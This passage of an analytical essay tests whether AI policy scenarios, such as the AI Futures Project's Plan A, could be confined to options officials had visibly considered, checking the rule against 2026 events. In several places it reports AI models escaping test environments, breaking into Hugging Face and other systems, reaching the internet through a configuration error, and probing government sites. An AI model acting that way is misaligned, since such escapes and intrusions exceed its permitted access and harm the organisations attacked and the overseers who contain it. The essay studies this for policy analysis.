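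In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, this time about what governments should do. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't stop superintelligence from coming but can slow it down until the world is ready.

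Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes its main convention in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". The authors therefore had to give China reasons to accept an enforced tie. They suppose that Beijing shares many of Washington's fears about AI and would gain from a tie because it is losing the race.

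In the story, the candidates in the 2028 presidential election debate five plans, and the winner carries one out. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists the odds that five of the authors gave each plan.

| Plan | What the United States does | Authors' odds of its happening |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% |
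| C | Spends part of its existing lead on safety | 10–20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25–50% |
| S | Halts the most advanced development for at least a few years | No separate figure |

These odds show that the authors did not choose their plan because they thought it likely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 per cent, for Plan A "or something like it", but either range means the authors think their advice will probably not be followed.

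The five plans omit some options that people could easily have named. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the United States could restrain itself and hope that China followed, and that this was "not even on this table of options". He also regretted that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, although there is already demand for regulation at home. He thinks that domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. According to Hamamoto, a supplement to the scenario does assess a version of Plan C with domestic regulation. The supplement gives it odds of 8 to 25 per cent, so the course left out of the main story is, by the scenario's own estimates, likelier than the one it recommends.

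Ferguson's demand that historians consider every outcome contemporaries had thought about would have helped here by adding options without ruling any out. A scenario writer who compared the five plans with the proposals already in circulation would have noticed that serious domestic regulation was missing.

The list isn't meant to be complete. A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asks other people to write competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. Its suggestions include international limits on AI chips, a single international project to build advanced AI, and a plan that begins with domestic regulation. The post also says that government reforms that are impossible today may become viable during a period of intense social change. A rule limiting scenarios to options that officials are visibly considering would exclude such reforms at first, and by the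 time they qualified, there might be little chance to work out the details.

### Asking what each actor would gain

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project challenges people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The exercise often reveals that they stopped thinking too soon. For example, someone who wants America to "beat China" to advanced AI has to say what America would do with its lead in the year or so before China caught up.

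The most important question in the test is "Is the world in equilibrium?", in the game-theory sense that no actor could do better by changing course alone. If a story has two rival countries sign an AI safety treaty and simply obey it, the writer has probably forgotten that each would look for ways to cheat.

This incentive test can give the opposite answer to Ferguson's rule. It admits an action that somebody would gain by taking, even if nobody has mentioned it, and rejects one that no minister would have reason to carry out, even if every minister is discussing it. The test allows for actors missing their best move through ignorance, failures of coordination or "not considering all possibilities", but the writer should state the reason. Levy similarly requires that historians, before restoring an option, explain why leaders neglected it.

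The test's weakness is that the writer decides what each actor's interests are. One reader commented that it fails for leaders such as President Trump, who the reader thought made decisions out of ego or whim. The reader imagined the Chinese leader insulting Trump on television about AI, which would leave America's interests unchanged but might transform its policy. The example may be exaggerated, but the general objection is sound. Leaders' statements about what they are considering are evidence about those particular people, whereas an analysis of incentives predicts only what a sensible person in their position would do.

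### The pause that needed a new technology

The incentive test proved useful while the authors were writing Plan A. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that neither side was cheating, and much of that technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. They say the discovery also changed their policy priorities in the real world.

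Some invented scores show why the missing technology mattered. Suppose each government scores 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly races while the other pauses, the one racing scores 4 and the other 0. If neither can check on the other, each does better by racing, whether the other pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so a pause would not last.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and that the other side then starts racing again, which reduces the cheat's score to 1. On average, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. If p is above one third, this is less than the 3 points for an honest pause. With these numbers, even fairly poor verification would make a pause stable.

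But verification doesn't make the race unstable. If both governments are racing, neither wants to pause alone, because its score would fall from 1 to 0. The incentive test therefore allows both a race and a joint pause, and a writer can't use it to determine which to expect. The outcome may depend on whether somebody in power proposes a pause and persuades the other side to expect one. A record of what leaders are considering would be very useful evidence about this, so a careful writer would use Ferguson's approach as well as the incentive test.

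Whether the forward rule would have barred the crash programme depends on whose thoughts count, as it did for Ferguson. Three months earlier, Harack (2025) had argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and state policy in the near term could make future agreements easier to verify. If an informed researcher's thoughts are enough, the authors could at least claim that somebody had considered the general idea. If only decision-makers count, the authors would have needed evidence that a government was weighing such a programme to include it. Without that evidence, the rule would have left them with a pause they knew would be hard to enforce and would not have let them fix it.

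The example also shows a difference between the past and the future. Nobody can now give medieval kings the knowledge and authority that Lebow thought they would have needed to quarantine Europe. Plan A also required technology that did not exist, but people could still build it. By July 2026 Alexander estimated that it would take one or two years to get ready, and he had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. A missing condition can make a counterfactual implausible, but finding one may be the most useful result of writing a scenario.

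### What a limit would catch

The best case for a limit is that Plan A applies the incentive test to China but exempts the United States, the government whose decision matters most. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that a scenario doesn't really test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He adds that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If Plan A has a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, the chance that it happens and the agreement is not seriously impaired a decade later is only about 2 to 8 per cent.

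A recommendation can be sound even if it is unlikely to be followed, since people rarely need advice to do what they were going to do anyway. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Friedman's objection is harder to answer when someone uses the story to show that the plan would work in practice. The plan's success depends on a president who understands the danger and acts on it for years, and the story assumes such a president without testing whether American politics could produce one.

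The forward rule would at least require the authors to look for evidence that somebody in Washington was considering a deal of this kind. It would exclude plans that no one in power had considered, but little else, because a single speech by a senator might satisfy it, and a politician can consider a plan without having the votes, patience or intention to carry it out.

A limit could also make a writer's assumptions easier to inspect. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the scenario's defenders, quotes Krier's complaint that such stories blur descriptive, predictive and normative statements, and that their detail can create "a false sense of coherence". According to Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of Plan A, similarly found it hard to tell which parts of the story were goals and which were there for realism. Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, replied by pointing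 to a supplement that separates them.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a detailed scenario may persuade even its own authors, much as invented life histories persuaded readers in the experiment Lebow cites. Writers could guard against this by citing, for each major choice in a scenario, any evidence that someone with the power to make that choice has considered it. Readers could then see where the story departs from current debate, even if they don't share the author's theory of how Beijing or Washington behaves. This would provide most of the benefit of Ferguson's rule without requiring writers to delete anything.

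### Options that are hidden or still to come

An outright ban would be harder to apply to the future than to the past, because governments conceal much of what they are considering. Historians waited decades for Kennedy's tapes and until 1987 for Rusk's letter, but scenario writers have to rely on speeches, leaks and interviews, which overrepresent the options that leaders like to be seen considering. A government planning to sabotage a rival's data centres, as in Plan B, would try to hide the plan, and if it succeeded, the forward rule would exclude the plan from scenarios.

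Where officials seldom debate in public, the lack of a public record that they discussed an option is especially weak evidence that they never considered it. The follow-up post to Plan A acknowledges that its authors know much more about AI than about politics, and asks for research on how China's leaders would view such a deal. Those leaders may have discussed one without anyone outside Beijing knowing.

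Scenarios can also change what leaders consider, whereas a counterfactual about 1914 cannot change what Asquith considered. *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance. Alexander defends Plan A by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The forward rule, which limits scenarios to options officials already consider, would make writers wait for officials to think of the plan themselves, possibly in the middle of the crisis. Oddly, if one writer broke the rule and an official read the result, every later writer could use the option without breaking it.

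This influence is a reason for care as well as a defence of new ideas. Hamamoto reports that the authors worry especially about Plan B, because a government could easily adopt the sabotage and forget the slowdown that was supposed to justify it. Publishing a dangerous option may make it more likely, even when the purpose is to argue against it. The forward rule offers little protection, since it would allow any dangerous option that officials had already begun to discuss.

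Finally, AI systems, rather than people, take some of the most important actions in these scenarios. In the UK government's "Take-Off" scenario, AI systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks, and *AI 2027* depends on Agent-4's goals. An AI system can do something that no official has considered. In July 2026, as Lawfare's interviewer pointed out, systems at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended. A defender of the rule could reply that researchers had long worried about AI escaping human control, so informed contemporaries had considered the general danger. But a scenario needs to describe particular actions, and a writer will learn more about those from tests of how AI systems behave than from a list of what officials have discussed.

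## What a considered-options rule would have allowed in April 2025

Part of the period that scenario writers described in 2025 has now passed, so we can check the forward rule against events. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. If *AI 2027* had included only options that decision-makers were visibly weighing that day, it could still have described an AI company that stops training its models because they have become dangerous, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. The reason for OpenAI's next pause, in September, would have been harder to include.

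### Terms of the test

The forward rule is as loosely worded as Ferguson's, so its main terms need definitions. A decision-maker is whoever has the power to take the action. That means a company's leaders if the action is to stop training a model, and the federal government if the action is to restrict one. Consideration is visible if a document or public statement from before 3 April 2025 shows the decision-maker treating the action as something it might do. Secret deliberations don't count, because a scenario writer could not have read them. A later event matches the record if the same kind of actor did the same kind of thing. This standard is generous, and a stricter one gives very different results.

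Each development gets one of four labels: considered by people with power, discussed only by outsiders, not on record, or not a choice at all. "Not on record" is the least secure label, since nobody can read everything that companies and officials publish, and a single overlooked memo would change it.

The exact day matters too. Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An author who finished on 3 April, the day *AI 2027* appeared, could not have cited this. The date matters less for the pauses. The revised framework requires safeguards during development once a model's abilities become "critical", but OpenAI had already adopted a similar requirement in 2023.

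### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company's reasons were the evidence about Astra and an incident in July, when other OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

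An author bound by the forward rule could have included a pause like this, because OpenAI had described one sixteen months before *AI 2027*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades a model's risk from low to critical in four categories, including cybersecurity. The company committed to stop developing any model whose risk would remain critical even with safeguards. It called pausing a "last resort" that might be necessary.

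It also worked through an example in which staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and now project that its successor will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once training finishes. The chief executive accepts their evidence, and the company stops training the successor until safeguards reduce the risk.

The example closely resembles what happened in August 2026, but not completely. In the example OpenAI acts on a forecast, whereas in 2026 it acted on tests of a model it had already built and on a break-in that had already happened. The example also has an outside auditor confirm that the safeguards work before the most dangerous development goes ahead, while OpenAI's August statement said only that it intended to involve external organisations. In 2023, however, the company had partly anticipated the Hugging Face incident when it said it would need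 dependable evidence that a model would not begin "critical"-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. Delaying a release was also an option on record, since OpenAI (2025) had reported in February of that year that a board committee could hold back a major release until safety concerns were resolved. Of all the developments in the test, these have the clearest claim to have been "considered by those with power".

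This case also favours Ferguson's approach over the incentive test that the AI Futures Project recommends. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that no single company could credibly slow down on its own, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Within three weeks, OpenAI had disclosed a pause of its own. Someone who wrote from the record would have kept that possibility, which they might have cut if they had thought only about competition.

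The company also had some incentive to pause. Two weeks is a short time to stop, and the pause may have helped it keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The framework was available to anyone in 2023, and someone who applied the incentive test carefully could have thought of this benefit, though it is easier to see in hindsight.

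The framework is odd evidence for a rule against invention. Many of its concerns were theoretical when OpenAI wrote it, as Axios points out, and the worked example depends on a prompting technique that nobody had discovered. OpenAI was writing scenarios, and if it had considered only decisions that executives already faced, a scenario writer in 2025 would have had much less to cite.

OpenAI paused again in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause also passes the test, because the 2023 framework has a fast-track procedure for a sudden change in the understanding of a model's safety. The case is weaker than for the August pause, though, because the framework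 bases a halt on a risk score, not on a failure of containment.

In cybersecurity tests during 2026, configuration mistakes also let AI models reach real systems. Nobody chose these mistakes, so they get the fourth label. If the forward rule covers only decisions, it would have let an author write about a company pausing but not about the kind of mistake that caused the pause.

### Anthropic, its rivals and the White House

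Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, moved in the opposite direction. It had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back this promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic had said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. By April 2025, both companies had said publicly that they might pause. The forward rule would have allowed a story in which Anthropic stops and OpenAI carries on, as well as the reverse. Most writers would probably have wrongly chosen Anthropic as the company that stops, because it had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

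Washington also restricted models directly. Beatrice Nolan describes how export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in 2026. The idea of such controls was already official policy in April 2025. A rule the Biden administration issued that January covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models. It restricted sending weights abroad, which differs from taking a commercial product out of use, but in both cases the US government applied export controls to AI models.

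The July letter is harder to classify. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort" to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

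If the letter expresses a wish among company leaders for some joint way to slow down, that wish was already on record. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. But the signatories wanted the government to act, and earlier discussion of government action came mostly from outsiders. In 2023, for example, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out how governments could monitor specialised chips to check that nobody was breaking rules on large training runs. Some official may have been considering such a programme by April 2025, and evidence of that would move the letter from the second label to the first.

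On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) specifies that the audits are to be independent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

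Most of this had precedents. OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and its December 2023 framework provided for audits by qualified, independent third parties. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In July 2023, however, a different president was in office. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Whether the rule would have allowed the accord therefore depends on whether it applies to the office or to the person who holds it. If the office counts, the accord was on record, because the presidency had already obtained voluntary promises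 from AI companies. If only Trump and his advisers count, a strict reader would have excluded the accord, because their public statements went against it.

Khong had to imagine a different prime minister to get a different British policy in 1938. No different president was needed in 2026, because the one who had seemed uninterested in AI safety signed an accord on it. He may not have changed his mind much, since the accord is voluntary and he continued to reject a slowdown. Still, his public position in April 2025 was a poor guide to what he would sign seventeen months later, especially after a summer in which AI systems broke into real companies.

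### Broad and narrow descriptions

So far, a match has required only that the same kind of actor did the same kind of thing. The next table shows how the results change if the description must include each event's defining details.

| Development in 2026 | Broad description | On record by April 2025? | Narrow description | On record by April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | A company pauses training because its models are dangerous | Yes | OpenAI stops reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models break into another company and a further model looks "critical" | Only the "critical" warning |
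| OpenAI's September pause | The same | Yes | OpenAI stops training because a model got online through a configuration error | Probably not |
| Anthropic's change of policy | A company relaxes its safety rules because of competitors | Yes | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause | Partly, since it had spoken of lowering safeguards |
| Suspension of Anthropic's models | Washington applies export controls to AI models | Yes | Export controls take commercial models out of use for weeks | Probably not |
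| The July letter | Company leaders want a joint way to slow down | Yes | Staff of rival companies ask Washington to back international tools for pacing | Only outsiders had discussed the tools |
| The September accord | AI companies make voluntary safety promises to the White House | Yes | Trump obtains promises that include outside audits | Probably not |
| Misconfigured tests | Not a choice | Does not apply | Not a choice | Does not apply |

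All six choices pass when described broadly, but none passes completely when described narrowly. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the description, as it did with the German invasion of Britain in Ferguson's book.

The rule would have allowed some descriptions of intermediate detail. "OpenAI stops training a model because of its skill at cyberattacks" is far more specific than "a company pauses training", but the 2023 worked example still covers it. Nothing in the framework covers the two-week length or the break-in at Hugging Face. It is doubtful that the framework covers even an intermediate description of the September pause. It discusses models that copy themselves out of the company's control, which is similar to a model finding its way onto the internet, but it treats self-copying as a level of capability to measure in advance.

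Some narrow details are hard to establish even after the event. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), written during the September pause, linked it to reports of AI agents going rogue, including incidents on federal websites that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. A month later, Reuters attributed the pause to the configuration error. Someone checking a scenario against the news in September would have compared it with a different trigger than someone checking in October.

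The number of pauses is unclear. Condon counts September's as the second in three months and dates the first to July. OpenAI says it stopped some uses of its models in research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest training run and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met new security standards. These could count as one pause or as four, so the accuracy of a forecast of "a single two-week pause" would depend on the counting method.

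Broad descriptions are no safer, because they can mean almost nothing. The Washington think tank IFP studied the July letter and found "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It suggested a narrower version, in which the government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies that crossed one to shift people and computing power towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Even under this version, IFP says, AI might improve much faster than it does today. So an author in 2025 could truthfully report that Altman had considered limiting the speed of AI, but a reader could not tell whether that meant slower or faster progress than in 2025.

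People who used the word in 2026 also disagreed about it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, nevertheless saw OpenAI's pause as a possible guide to pacing, by which she meant companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

The right level of detail depends on what the scenario is for. A government department that wants to know whether AI companies might ever stop training needs only the broad option, which the record of April 2025 contained. A security team that wants to prevent the next escape needs the cause, which the record mostly lacked. Whoever applies the rule should choose the level before looking at what happened, because afterwards it is easy to pick wording that gives the preferred result. The descriptions in the table rely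 on hindsight about 2026, and someone who wanted the rule to succeed or fail could have worded them differently.

The sample is also small. If only 70 per cent of the important choices of 2026 had been on record in April 2025, six picked at random would still all pass about 12 per cent of the time (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). These six were not picked at random, either. They concern AI safety, on which the companies had published detailed policies, partly to show regulators and the public that they had thought about it. Decisions about prices, layoffs or military contracts might have left a much thinner record. Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which explained its pauses at length, so the test provides little evidence about companies that publish less.

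### Options on record that nobody took

A scenario writer needs to know how many of the options under consideration would happen, but checking events against the record shows only how many of those events had been considered.

OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for halting a model's release at one level of danger and its development at a higher one, in each of four categories (cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). That makes eight kinds of halt, and Astra accounts for one or two of them. In the framework's other worked example, OpenAI holds back a model that could sway opinion across a whole country, but none of the pauses described here involved persuasion. In April 2025, a story about a model too persuasive to release would have counted as "on record" just as much as one about a model too good at hacking.

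Governments had considered larger steps. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This was its leading recommendation that year, and any author following the rule could have built a scenario around it. Yet in 2026 competing private companies were still training the leading American models. An advisory commission may not count as a decision-maker, but then the rule would exclude a proposal that Congress had received.

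A licensing system for advanced AI had better support from people with power. Altman recommended one to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to run it. Three years later the White House chose a voluntary accord instead. A scenario in which Washington licensed the largest models by 2026 would have satisfied the rule more easily than the accord Trump signed.

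These failures show that being on the record was no reason to expect an option to happen, but not that considered options are a bad guide. Most options fail, whether or not anyone has considered them, and one that a senator backs may still be far likelier than one no senator has heard of. Measuring that advantage would require comparing the success rates of considered and unconsidered options, and nobody can list the unconsidered ones. An author who wanted the likeliest course still had to judge which of the recorded options had enough support, and the defeat of the California bill was probably better evidence about its support than the fact that legislators had considered it.

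The hardest option to classify is a pause ordered by the US government. The best-known demand for one before April 2025 came from outside government. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Thousands of people signed it, including some prominent in the industry, but they could not make the government act.

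In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vance whether the government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance answered. "That's a good question." He said part of his doubt was about China, which might not pause if America did.

Whether Vance's answer counts as visible consideration depends on the definition. He held high office and weighed a real argument against pausing, and the record shows less than that for many ministers in July 1914. But he was answering an interviewer who had asked whether the government could pause, not whether he wanted it to. If consideration requires a decision-maker to treat the action as something he might do, his answer falls just short. If taking the possibility seriously is enough, a government pause became available to scenario writers that month. It was still only a possibility in September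 2026, when, with OpenAI's training stopped, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

Vance gave his answer about seven weeks too late for *AI 2027* to use it. He had read the scenario, which may have influenced his answer.
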